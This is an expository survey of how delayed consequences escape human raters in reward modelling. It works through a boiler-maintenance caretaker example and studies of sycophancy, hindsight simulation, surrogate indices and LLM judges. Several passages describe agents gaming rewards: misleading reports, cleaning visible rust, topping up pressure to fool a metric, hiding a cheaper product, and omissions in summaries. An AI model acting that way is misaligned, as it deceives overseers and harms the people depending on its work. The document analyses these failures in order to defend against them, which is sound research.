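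Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, found signs that a chatbot can make users feel better right away but do harm over time. For three weeks, they assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic chatbot that agreed with users' views, a neutral one that offered several perspectives, a challenging one, or none. Users of the sycophantic chatbot consistently felt better after the conversations and found them more helpful. But over the study they reported less satisfaction with their real-life social interactions than users of the neutral chatbot did (5.51 versus 5.70 on a 7-point scale).

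In a separate study, 500 people briefly tried all three chatbots, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. A designer who trained on that choice would select for the behaviour that was associated with lower satisfaction in the three-week study. The drop in satisfaction was small, though, and the team had preregistered it as an exploratory measure. People also did not spend less time with others.

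Longer studies don't always find an effect. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes a four-week study by Fang and colleagues. Their updated report found that the type of chatbot or conversation the researchers assigned had no significant effect. People who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse, but this may be because unhappy people use chatbots more.

The new experiments show that first ratings can exaggerate a benefit and miss a modest harm. They ran for weeks and measured effects on the people who gave the ratings. A rater who never lives in the building will notice even fewer of the consequences of a skipped visit.

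### How people judge a long episode

Longer clips can show drawbacks that appear late, but people don't judge long episodes by adding up the moments. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, showed 32 students short, plotless films, such as penguins diving off a glacier or a medical film of an amputation. Each film came in two versions, one about three times as long as the other. Students moved a slider to report their feelings second by second, then marked their overall pleasure or discomfort on a 100-millimetre line after each film.

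Tripling the length of the pleasant films raised the average mark from 50 to 53, which could easily be chance. For the unpleasant films the mark rose from 55 to 65, but the students' discomfort had also become more intense as those films went on. Once Fredrickson and Kahneman allowed for the most intense moment and the final moment, length had practically no further effect. They call this duration neglect. The related peak-end rule predicts people's overall verdict from the average of the most intense moment and the last one.

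Raters judge an agent's behaviour from outside, so an earlier study by Varey and Kahneman is closer to their task. People read another person's discomfort scores, taken every five minutes. They judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 to be less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8, although it adds five more minutes of discomfort. The longer series has a higher total (19 against 15) but a lower average of its peak and final scores (6 against 8).

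A rater who followed the rule would miss slow harm by a caretaker agent. Suppose one agent keeps the heating a little too low, and the tenants' discomfort is 3 in each of ten winter weeks. Another heats the building properly, so discomfort is 0 except in one midwinter week, when it is 6. Total discomfort is 30 under the first agent and 6 under the second, but the average of peak and end is 3 for both. The rater would therefore score the two agents equally, even after watching footage of the whole winter.

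The students rated films one at a time, and a side-by-side comparison may draw more attention to length. Relying on memory seems to make length count for less. In a second experiment, 96 students ranked the films at the end of the session, and length affected their ranking of unpleasant films less when they hadn't known in advance that they would rank them.

The weight people give to an ending may also depend on whether they think it is final. In an earlier study by Fredrickson, people held several conversations with a new acquaintance. Their feelings during the last conversation closely matched their view of the relationship as a whole if they believed it was over, but the match disappeared if they expected to meet again. The end of a clip can look final even when the agent has one unbroken life, so a designer could try telling raters that the agent's life continues after the clip.

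### Three reasons for choosing the sooner result

A rater who prefers the skipped visit may not know what has already happened. The hand's distance from the object, a suppressed error message and an earlier service visit were all facts at the time of the clip, so a better view or a fuller record could have shown them.

The rater may also know everything that has happened so far but make a wrong forecast. Such a rater needs to see outcomes or learn the true odds.

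Or the rater may simply care more about the present, which needn't be a mistake. Suppose a visit cost 4 units instead of 1 and still prevented an expected loss of 5 nine months later. An owner who had to borrow at more than 35% a year would be right to skip it. At the original price, skipping the visit would make sense only if the rater counted a cost one year away at less than 12% of its full value. A preference for sooner results is therefore an unlikely explanation in the boiler example, unless the rater won't bear the later loss. A tenant who is moving out in the spring has little reason to pay to prevent a breakdown next winter, but the owner and the next tenant would want it prevented. The designer then has to decide whose preference the reward model should learn.

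### Tests that reveal the bias

A designer can separate the three causes by changing one thing about the question at a time, in this order:

| Change to the question | Cause if the rater switches to the visit |
|---|---|
| Show the service record and more views of the same day | Missing information |
| Also state the true risk of 10% | Wrong forecast |
| Keep all this, but move the possible failure from nine months ahead to the next day | Preference for sooner results |

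Some raters will take a stated risk as a hint about which answer the designer wants. To check for this, a control group could judge a new boiler with a stated risk of zero. If its members also switch to the visit, they are following the hint.

The most direct test is to have raters judge the same clip before and after they see what happens next. The first judgment is foresight feedback, given before the consequences are known, and the second is hindsight feedback. A program can also simulate what happens next, as in the RLHS experiments, which use hindsight feedback for training.

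When failures are rare, showing one sequel per clip can make this test misleading. A rater who believes the risk is 1% picks the serviced boiler 38% of the time before seeing what happens. In nine sequels out of ten, the neglected boiler runs without trouble, and the rater then picks the serviced one only 27% of the time. In the tenth, it fails, and the rater almost always picks the serviced one. The overall share falls to 34%, so hindsight seems to confirm that skipping the service was wise. If the designer instead shows a representative set of a hundred sequels, ten of them with failures, a rater who considers the whole set should pick the serviced boiler 98% of the time.

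The designer can run the test without waiting nine months, because old maintenance records already contain both the decisions and their outcomes. The software can cut clips from these records and hide what happened next from the raters. Raters can also state how likely they think a failure is. A rater who believes the risk is 1% expects one failure in a hundred skipped visits, while the records would contain about ten.

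New products have no such records. *Position* (2026), which argues that developers should optimise language models for users' well-being, proposes asking willing users again days or weeks later. Developers would use the answers first for evaluation, and for training only after validating them. The choice of question matters. After a month in Kirk and colleagues' experiment, the relationship-seeking chatbots had a clear advantage in people's wish for future companionship, a reduced advantage in how engaging they were, and no advantage in emotional health. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* recommends that researchers specify what would count as a harmful change, and why.

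Using a system may have changed what a person wants, so their later answer isn't always better informed. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their feelings with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a person next time. They chose immediately afterwards, so the change may not last. One safeguard is to show the outcomes to raters who haven't used the system.

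The test also has to continue during training. Until the agent discovers that a clean boiler wins approval, no clip shows a boiler that is clean but neglected, and raters may pass every check. The designer should therefore test the newest behaviour at regular intervals, without telling raters which version of the agent produced it. If first-day approval keeps rising while approval after representative sequels stays flat, the agent is probably learning to make raters expect a better outcome without producing one.

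## Letting raters see the consequences before they answer

Showing raters what happened next can expose a bad forecast. The designer can also train the agent on the answers raters give afterwards, so that the reward depends less on what they guessed from a first-day clip. For the boiler, however, the designer must first obtain a consequence that lies nine months ahead, and there are three ways to do this.

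| Procedure | What the rater sees | Time needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | The real nine months | Nine months | The failures are real, and each building shows only one outcome |
| Simulate | One or more invented continuations | Minutes or hours | The simulator may have the odds wrong |
| Measure early | A reading from the first weeks, with the outcome it predicts | A few weeks | The agent may learn to improve only the reading |

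### Waiting for the real outcome

Waiting gives raters the best evidence, because nobody has to know in advance what might go wrong. Online platforms have long experience of waiting for results. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Typical experiments on these platforms last between three days and three months, although the companies care about results over a quarter or a year. The experts agreed that short-run and long-run effects usually point the same way, but listed exceptions. When Facebook began sending some people only relevant notifications, they spent less time on the site at first, but after a year they spent more time there than people who still got every notification. The experts concluded that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment.

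Waiting to see the consequences causes harm, though. If an agent skips the visit in 100 buildings so that raters can see what happens, it saves 100 units but causes about ten heating failures, which cost 500. Any boiler engineer could have explained in advance what the reward model learns from these failures. The designer can limit the damage by stopping at the first flood, but then the raters learn less. Platforms have this problem too. According to Sigerson and colleagues, teams usually end experiments with very bad early results, so the long records contain little evidence about serious harm.

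Waiting is better suited to decisions with mild, reversible consequences, such as a new heating schedule, where tenants can be asked in the spring whether they still like it. Even then, someone has to collect the outcome. *Position* points out that chatbot companies rarely learn whether a conversation later changed what the user did. When a late rating does arrive, the learning algorithm still has to connect it with the original decision.

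### Simulating the outcome

*RLHS*, short for Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, simulates the consequences of an assistant's advice instead of waiting for them (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025; final version July 2026). Its theory concerns a user who talks to an assistant and then acts on what it said. How things turn out for the user afterwards is what matters, but ordinary training asks for a rating when the conversation ends.

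Write $z$ for the user's state of mind after the conversation and $s$ for a possible state of the world. Let $U(s,z)$ be the total benefit the user can expect if the world is really in state $s$ and the user acts as someone in state of mind $z$ would. In simplified notation, the two values are

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \sum_s b(s \mid z)\,U(s,z), \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \sum_s P(s)\,U(s,z)$$

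In the foresight value, $b(s \mid z)$ is the probability the user assigns to each state of the world after the conversation. An assistant can raise the foresight value by making the user too hopeful. In the hindsight value, the probabilities $P(s)$ come from a world model, a program that simulates what happens next. The assistant's words still affect what the user does, because $z$ remains inside $U$, but they don't affect $P(s)$. A false promise therefore raises the hindsight value only if it leads the user to do something that turns out well.

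A caretaker agent that reports that a neglected boiler is in excellent condition can raise the foresight value of skipping the visit, much as cleaning off the rust did. A simulator that uses the true risk of 10% gives −5 with or without the report, so the agent gains nothing by writing it.

This works only if the report doesn't affect the simulator's output. Liang and colleagues ensure this by leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt. The world model may still make mistakes, but nothing the assistant says can cause them.

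If the simulator's predictions about a boiler are based on its casing, a caretaker agent that cleans off the rust will distort those predictions, just as it misled the rater. The simulator needs information that the agent can't tamper with, such as readings from a sealed sensor or the engineer's own records.

Liang and colleagues also prove how much hindsight can miss. If a rater sees $N$ steps of consequences, the measured difference between two ways of acting is off by at most

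$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest rewards a step can bring. For an agent with a discount factor of 0.999 per day, nine months of hindsight only reduce this limit to 76% of its value without hindsight. The limit is a worst case, and nine months are enough for the boiler because the failure comes by then. But the limit has no term for errors in the simulation, which tend to grow as $N$ does.

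The experiments used chatbots that advise customers in an online shop, with similar versions for restaurants and courses. Each training comparison went through these steps:

1. The software invents three products, such as televisions, with prices and eight features each. The chatbot sees the full list, but the customer has to ask.
2. A simulated customer with one firm requirement talks to a chatbot in each of two shops, then decides what to buy, if anything.
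3. The world model works out whether the purchase meets the requirement and tells the customer.
4. The simulated customer says which shop gave better service.

The team left out the third step for ordinary training with immediate feedback. The chatbots were two small language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, served as both customer and world model. The team collected 11,000 comparisons for each kind of advice. In one version of the experiment, they trained a reward model on the comparisons and then used it to train the chatbot. In another, they trained the chatbot directly on the comparisons.

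The team scored each purchase by its true utility. A product that fails the requirement scores −1, and buying nothing scores 0. A suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible score is 1. With a reward model and immediate feedback, Llama-2-7B averaged a utility of −0.71, although the simulated customers were almost perfectly satisfied. With hindsight feedback, it averaged 0.18. When the small chatbot model also served as the world model, its simulations were less accurate, but utility fell only to 0.12.

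### A trial with 200 shoppers

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online to use two versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained on immediate feedback and the other with hindsight. Each person shopped once for a product with a required feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. They could ask about the feature and the price before buying something or leaving. They then rated the service from 1 to 5. After that, buyers learned whether their product had the required feature. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

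| Chatbot's training | Rating at once | Rating after the outcome | True utility | Regret (share of products returned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| Hindsight simulation | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

People rated the chatbots almost equally at first, so a designer with only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one. After people saw the outcome, their rating of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback fell by more than a point, while their rating of the honest one hardly changed. The differences in later rating, utility and regret were all far too large to be due to chance.

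This is good evidence that raters can reward answers that raise false hopes, and that hindsight can remove much of that reward. It is weak evidence about distant consequences, because the outcome was a single imaginary purchase revealed within the same session, and the median session lasted 4 minutes 54 seconds. The simulator used in training only had to determine whether a listed product had a listed feature, which is far easier than predicting how nine months in a building will go.

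Hindsight also allowed a subtler kind of bad advice. Liang and colleagues report one failure in which a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The hindsight-trained chatbot presented a $950 model as the only suitable one, although a $770 model also had adjustable racks. The customer bought the $950 model, which met the requirement. In this form of training, customers learned about the product they had bought but not about the others, so the chatbot was not penalised for hiding a cheaper option.

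A caretaker agent could exploit the same gap by ordering unnecessary visits. After each one, the rater sees nine months without trouble and no sign that a new boiler would have run just as well without the visit. Waiting longer can't provide that evidence, because a building goes through each winter only once, but a simulator can rerun the same winter without the visit.

### A simulated year in hours

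Benchmarks for language-model agents already simulate consequences over much longer periods. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), an agent runs a simulated vending machine. Each task is simple, but performance often deteriorates over a long run, which testing each task separately would miss. Vending-Bench 2 covers a full business year. *AutoVend* (2026) explains that such tests differ from shorter ones because a seller's decisions affect stock and cash long after the seller makes them.

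These benchmarks score an agent mainly by the money it ends up with and don't need raters. But a designer could have people compare two simulated years, perhaps from summaries, and train a reward model on their answers. The raters might object to things a bank balance doesn't record, such as how the agent treated its customers.

The software could compare two decisions in the same winter by saving the state of the building and running the next nine months twice, once with the visit and once without, with the same weather and unrelated breakdowns both times. In the earlier example, other costs typically made two nine-month clips differ by about 23 units. Here those costs would be nearly identical, so almost all of the difference between the clips would come from the cost of the visit and of any boiler failure.

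Not every simulator can do this. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) notes that language models play the suppliers in Vending-Bench 2, and that their replies vary from run to run. The simulated suppliers in *E-Commerce Bench* behave reproducibly. A caretaker's simulator would need to repeat the same chance events within a pair of runs and draw new ones for the next pair, because raters would learn nothing about risk if every run had the same winter.

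Errors build up as the simulated period gets longer. A simulator that gets each day right 99% of the time has only a 7% chance of getting all 270 days right. Many of these errors won't affect the boiler. The dangerous error is a wrong failure rate, which running more simulations doesn't correct. If the simulated risk is 1%, a hundred simulated winters will show about one flood, and the rater will confidently prefer to skip the visit. The designer should therefore check simulated failure rates against old maintenance records. The estimate doesn't have to be very accurate, since anything above 2% leads to the right decision.

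People may be harder to simulate than boilers. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) tested language models that were supposed to play students with a particular misconception. When given feedback, the models dropped the misconception and solved the problem from scratch, even if the feedback addressed a different mistake. Simulated tenants might likewise accept any explanation for a cold flat, and the simulation would then understate how long real tenants stay angry.

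*Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) also describes training with simulated people, but in a setting where mistakes are more serious than a bad purchase. The model was trained on simulated first interviews with patients. In 256 simulated cases designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, the training more than halved the rate at which the model underestimated how urgently a patient needed care. It is not yet known whether the training improves the relationship with a patient over repeated meetings. The paper concludes that simulated tests can rank models but can't measure how far apart they are. That is a serious limit for a caretaker agent, because the decision to service a boiler depends on whether the expected loss is larger than the price of the visit.

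### Predicting the outcome from an early measurement

Economists often face the same delay, and they have a method that needs neither a simulator nor a long wait. A job-training scheme may affect people's careers for a decade, but officials want to know within a year or two whether it works. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines a new experiment, which records who received the training and their early results, with older records, which show both early and late results but not who received any training.

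From the older records, they estimate the late result $Y$ to expect for a person with early results $S$ and background $X$. This prediction is the surrogate index:

$$\mu(s,x) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid S=s,\ X=x\,]$$

They then calculate the index for everyone in the new experiment. If chance decided who received the training, the estimated long-run effect is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mu(S,X) \mid \text{trained}] - \mathbb{E}[\mu(S,X) \mid \text{not trained}]$$

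For the boiler, the early measurement could be water pressure after one month. Suppose 20% of neglected boilers have lost pressure by then, half of those fail within nine months, and no other boilers fail. The overall risk is still 10%. The index is −25 for a boiler that has lost pressure and 0 for any other. Skipping the visit therefore scores 20% of −25, or −5, and the designer knows this after one month.

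The index is also less noisy than the real outcome. With the index, the learner needs 25 neglected boilers for the 4-unit advantage of servicing to reach two standard errors, provided the older records give accurate failure rates. It needed about 56 when it used the real outcome with other costs removed.

Raters could see the pressure reading together with the failure rate it predicts. They could also watch footage of what happened to older boilers with the same reading. One version of Athey and colleagues' method matches each new case to the most similar old ones, and a designer could choose the footage the same way.

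The method depends on three assumptions. People who received the training must be comparable with those who didn't, which random assignment ensures. Early results must predict late ones in the same way in both sets of data. The most demanding assumption, called surrogacy, is that once we know a person's early results and background, knowing whether that person received the training doesn't improve the prediction of late results.

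Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in Riverside, California. Over the 36 quarters, or nine years, that researchers followed the participants, the programme raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points. The team set Riverside's late results aside and built the index from records of three other places in California.

| Quarters of early results used | Effect on employment so far | Long-run effect predicted by the index |
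|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

The early gains were much larger than the lasting ones, so assuming they would continue would have meant overestimating the programme's effect. The index came close to the true effect seven and a half years early when it used six quarters of data, but it was badly wrong with only one quarter, and its standard error of 0.3 points did not reflect how wrong it was. The team could tell that six quarters were enough only because it had nine years of results to check against. Athey and colleagues therefore propose a library that records which early measurements have worked for which kinds of programme.

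### When the agent optimises the early measurement

The Riverside programme wasn't designed to raise its surrogate index, whereas an agent trained on an index learns to raise it by any means available, including actions that have no effect on the real outcome.

Suppose the agent discovers that topping up the water, which carries a penalty of 0.1 units, keeps the pressure normal. The leak remains, and 10% of these boilers still fail. The index predicts no failures, so topping up without a visit scores −0.1, against −1 for a visit. The true average for topping up without a visit is −5.1. Surrogacy stopped holding once the agent had a reason to interfere with the pressure.

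Hidden causes in the older records can have a similar effect. Careful owners may clean their boilers and also replace worn valves, so clean boilers fail less often. An index that uses cleanliness will then reward an agent that only cleans. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that such hidden causes can make a change look good because it raises short-term engagement, even though it drives users away in the long run.

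Athey and colleagues give the example of clickbait. If past advertisements were informative, clicks predict purchases, but a misleading advertisement can get clicks without selling anything. They suggest adding further measurements, such as the time people spend on the seller's website. This makes the index harder to game, though an agent can learn to raise several measurements at once. One expert at the workshop described a cruder case. If activity on day 7 has predicted activity on day 60, a team can raise the day 7 figure by sending everybody a notification every seven days, but the figure then no longer predicts activity on day 60.

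Such a reversal can take more than a month to appear. Facebook switched off some quality controls, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active.

The evidence from ordinary product changes is more favourable. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023), Sigerson and colleagues report that in 95% of the Netflix experiments they examined, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) uses an index to choose a policy for targeting customers. Estimates from the index soon matched the effect on revenue over 18 months, while policies chosen to maximise revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing practice.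 But neither study involved a learning system that spent months searching for weaknesses in the index.

An agent with one unbroken life breaks the assumption in another way. The index treats the decision as a single event whose effects have all begun to show by the measurement. If the agent's policy has changed, it will keep making different decisions afterwards, and a pressure reading from the first month can't reflect them.

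Sigerson and colleagues say that nobody can validate an index without running some long experiments. A designer could train on monthly readings but follow a random sample of buildings for the full nine months. Once boilers with normal pressure start failing, the designer should rebuild the index. The check takes nine months, during which an agent trained on the readings could top up many boilers.

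### Good decisions with bad luck

A true outcome can also mislead a rater, because people judge decisions by how they turned out. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave students descriptions of other people's medical decisions and gambles, along with the results. Although the students understood that they had all the relevant information available to the decision maker, they rated the thinking as better and the decision maker as more competent when the result was good. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the first experiment with 692 people instead of 20 and again found outcome bias.

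Nine skipped visits out of ten turn out well, so a rater with this bias will usually praise the caretaker for saving money. The same rater may blame a caretaker who booked the visit if an unrelated burst pipe floods the cellar. The rater isn't making a mistake if the question is which nine months went better, but it is a mistake to treat the answer as a judgment of the decision.

As with the sequels in the earlier test, the remedy is to show raters several futures for each decision, which a simulator can generate. Suppose the simulator uses the correct risk of 10%, and the rater compares the average total across futures where the service was skipped with the −1 for a serviced boiler.

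| Simulated futures per decision | Chance that no future contains a failure | Chance of choosing the serviced boiler |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 34% |
| 4 | 66% | 52% |
| 10 | 35% | 74% |
| 30 | 4% | 90% |
| 100 | Less than 0.01% | 96% |

With four futures, the visit gets a slim majority, and most of the remaining error is gone by 30. With 100 futures, the figure stays slightly below the 98% for a set with exactly ten failures, because random sets sometimes contain fewer. Rarer failures require more futures, because at a risk of 1 in 1,000, even a set of 100 would contain no failures nine times out of ten.

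These figures depend on the rater averaging many futures, which people do badly. A rater who sees one vivid flood among thirty quiet winters might give it too much weight or dismiss it as a freak event. Telling the rater how many futures ended in failure would help, but perhaps not enough. Lewis and Simmons (2020) found that people are more motivated to improve their chances of success when those chances are already high. If raters think the same way, they will give more credit for cutting a risk from 10% to zero than for cutting it from 90% to 80%, although each cut saves 5 units on average.

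The designer can avoid this by leaving the averaging to software. Raters compare endings, such as a flooded cellar and an engineer's bill, without knowing which decision came before them, so they can't blame the caretaker for bad luck. The software then weights each ending by how often it follows each decision in the simulations. Comparing one flood with one bill can't show how much worse the flood is, so raters could compare the flood with different numbers of bills until their answers are evenly split, which should happen at about 50 bills.

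## Condensing a long record so that raters can compare it

Once the designer has waited nine months, or simulated them, the rater has two records to compare, which together would take a year and a half to watch. Software can pick out a few important moments, or a language model can write summaries. Helpers can answer narrower questions about the record, or a model can read all of it and report to the rater. Each of these methods leaves things out. If one omits the cancelled visit and the boiler happens to survive, the rater will see only that the caretaker saved money.

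### Choosing the moments that matter

Sports scouts often judge a player from a video of key moments. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, apply the same idea to agents. Their algorithm uses the agent's Q-values, which are its own estimates of the total reward that would follow each possible action. The importance of a state $s$ is the gap between the best action and the worst:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

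With the settings from their experiments, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The agent plays 50 simulated games, and the software calculates the importance of every state it meets.
2. The software keeps a shortlist of five moments. Once the list is full, a new moment gets in only by being more important than the least important one on it, which it replaces.
3. For each moment, the software saves a clip of 40 steps that ends ten steps after it. It also leaves a gap between moments so that the clips don't overlap.

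Amir and Amir tested the summaries on three Pac-Man agents of different skill. Forty people watched summaries of two agents at a time and chose one to play on their behalf, with a 10-cent bonus for picking the better agent. The odds of a correct choice were 12 times as high with these summaries as with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The opening clips were especially misleading when people compared the strongest agent with the weakest, perhaps because the strongest took more risks early. In a second experiment with 48 people, a variant that avoids similar clips helped further when two agents were hard to tell apart.

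People's confidence didn't reliably track their accuracy. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers of a short summary think they have seen enough because they don't know what it omits.

In the boiler example, the importance of the decision depends on the risk the agent believes in:

| Risk the agent believes in | Value of booking the visit | Value of skipping it | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1 | −5 | 4 |
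| 2% | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1% | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0% | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the year contains five other decisions, such as how to heat the building in a cold snap, and each has an importance of 2. Those five fill the summary whenever the agent puts the risk below 6%. An agent that believes the risk is 1% will skip the visit, and its summary won't show that it did. Amir and Amir acknowledge the general problem that a poor agent may not recognise the states that people would consider important.

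Even a clip of the decision would not show its result. At one step per day, the clip would end ten days after the skipped visit. A clip of the flood would begin about a month before the flood, too late to show the decision.

Amir and Amir suggest combining the importance values of several agents, which helps if at least one of them has learned the risk. *I Don't Think So* (2021) proposes showing the states in which two agents disagree, since separate summaries of a good and a bad agent can look alike if both act sensibly in the most important states. If one caretaker books the visit and the other skips it, this method can reveal the decision even when neither agent rates it as important, but not if both skip it.

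### Helpers that answer smaller questions

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, propose a more general remedy for outcomes that people can't judge unaided. One of their reasons is delayed effects, such as those of releasing a new gene into an ecosystem. Their method, recursive reward modelling, trains a series of agents:

1. People train a first agent, by ordinary reward modelling, on a task they can judge themselves.
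2. That agent helps people judge the work of a second agent, for example by summarising data or solving part of the problem.
3. The second agent helps people judge a third, and so on.

If the second agent writes a fantasy novel, helpers might summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. For the boiler, one helper could compare the engineer's invoices with the manufacturer's service schedule, and another could sort the tenants' complaints. People can check both kinds of work in minutes. The rater then uses the helpers' answers to compare two caretakers.

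The method relies on evaluation being easier than doing the task. This is plausible for a missed service, which a helper can find by checking the invoices, but a helper can only forecast a failure that hasn't happened yet.

The questions also have to cover everything that matters. Leike and colleagues warn that a new agent might push any neglected aspect in an arbitrary direction. For example, if no helper asks about maintenance, training will favour caretakers that save money on it. They suggest having one agent propose the list of questions and another look for gaps in it, or judging the list by later real-world outcomes. The paper sets out a research programme and doesn't test this scheme.

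### A tree of summaries

An early large test of a related idea used novels. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained versions of GPT-3, a language model that could read only 2,048 tokens at once, to summarise books that averaged more than 100,000 words. The software built a tree:

1. It cut each book into about 200 passages, and the model summarised each one.
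2. It joined these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarised each group. This left about 20 summaries.
3. It repeated this with up to eight summaries at a time until one remained, usually after two more rounds.

At every level, raters compared two summaries of the same input, and the team trained a reward model on their choices. The raters didn't need to know the book. Reading a whole book and summarising it took a person more than 13 hours, over 50 times as long as one of these small tasks.

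To test the results, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and scored the summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, and human summaries sometimes received these scores too. But on average, the model's summaries were much worse than those written by people. The model's whole-book summaries also scored lower than its work on any single level of the tree, because each level added its own errors.

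Some errors came from missing context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, and the model summarized this as a marriage proposal. The tree also had trouble with details that become important only later, as in a detective story. A skipped visit is such a detail, because the week in which it happens looks ordinary.

The experiment shows that people can supervise work on a text they haven't read, but the model itself wrote the summaries. Wu and colleagues didn't test whether such summaries would let raters choose correctly between two long stretches of an agent's behaviour.

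### Models that read the whole record

Newer models can accept much longer inputs, so researchers often give one the whole record, or parts sampled from throughout it, and ask for a verdict. Most tests of these model judges use agents that operate websites, phones or computers.

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) collected expert verdicts on 1,302 runs by web agents. When the best of 12 model judges called a run successful, it was right about 70% of the time. Two experts agreed on 89% of the runs that both judged. The model judges also had to flag unnecessary actions that might cause side effects. Only about 7% of one small model's warnings were correct, so a rater would soon learn to ignore them.

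Later that year, *CUARewardBench* (2025) reported better results from requiring several judgements to be unanimous. When the judgements agreed that a run was successful, they were right 90% of the time, compared with 82% for single steps. All the runs had fewer than 25 steps.

In 2026, the best automated judges came close to people at deciding whether an agent had finished a task. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, tested judges on 931 phone runs, and the best verdicts were 90.9% accurate. Pairs of people agreed 88.4% of the time. The team measured accuracy against labels that people had settled by discussion, so the higher figure doesn't mean the judge was better than people. In *iPrefBench* (2026), the judge agreed with people on 97% of task verdicts across 100 phone runs. *iOSWorld* (2026) reports more modest agreement between its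 judge and each of four people, at least 0.64 on a scale that corrects for chance and on which 1 is perfect.

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the longest records. Its computer tasks can take hundreds of steps and have about nine subgoals on average, each of which depends on earlier ones. People needed 5 to 20 hours to label one task. The best judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, processed each run in a single request, and judging the runs cost about $250 in total. Its labels for the final status of subgoals were correct 94.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for a second person's.

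The step-by-step judgements were much less even. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and give rare and common answers equal weight:

| Question about each step | Model judge | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal does the step serve? | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Does the step complete the subgoal? | 94.3 | 97.6 |
| Does the step make progress? | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Is the subgoal possible at all? | 61.9 | 91.6 |

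The judge recognised finished work almost as well as people did but was much worse at telling whether a step helped with something unfinished. It was also too optimistic, calling subgoals impossible in 5.1% of cases, compared with 15.3% for people. Longer reasoning generally made this model even more optimistic. Judging whether a skipped visit endangers next winter's heating is more like judging progress than completion, so a model judge may be good at identifying what the caretaker did but poor at predicting the consequences.

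A model that reads the whole record could also help with credit assignment. In *SEAgent* (2025), a model reads a finished run and either labels it a success or marks the first error. Training then discourages that action and encourages the ones before it. If a model traced a flooded cellar to the visit skipped nine months earlier, training could discourage that decision directly. But when the boiler survives, as it usually does, a model that lacks information about the risk may label the whole run a success, and training would encourage the skipped visit along with everything else.

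### What goes missing on the way to the rater

Errors build up as a record passes through several summaries. If each summary has a 90% chance of keeping the cancelled visit, it is still there 81% of the time after two rounds and 66% of the time after the four rounds in a typical book tree. Poor summaries also made the ratings less reliable. Wu and colleagues found that raters agreed less when they worked from less coherent summaries.

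Wu and colleagues suggest letting raters consult the original text when a summary is confusing. They didn't try this because their models could read so little at once and because it would have made the raters' task harder. The tree makes such checks practical, since a rater can trace a doubtful statement to the passage it came from. Leike and colleagues hope that groups of agents, or agents trained to search for mistakes, could keep errors from growing, but they leave the question open.

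Tracing a statement back to its source doesn't help with something that no summary mentions. Wu and colleagues give the example of resentment that builds through many small details in a novel, each too minor for a chapter summary. A caretaker that keeps the flats slightly too cold causes harm of this kind. Each weekly summary can truthfully describe the week as quiet, and the quarterly summary then describes the whole quarter that way. Wu and colleagues think a model could learn better ways to divide a text, but they doubt this would solve the whole problem.

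Totals work better than prose for harms that someone can measure. Software can add up the hours below 19 degrees and pass the sum to the rater unchanged. The rater would then see the difference in total discomfort between the two heating styles compared earlier, which the peak-end rule hides.

Averages have the opposite weakness, because one failure barely changes the average of a long record. *SeekJudge* (2026) combines a score for the whole run with the average score of its steps, so that an agent can't raise its score by taking more steps. But if a caretaker gets 1 for each good day and 0 for the day it skips the visit, its average over a year falls only from 1 to 0.997. Scoring the finished run against a list of weighted criteria, as *SWE-TRACE* (2026) does for programming agents, avoids this. A criterion such as "all services up to date" can then count for a tenth of the score, however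 long the record is.

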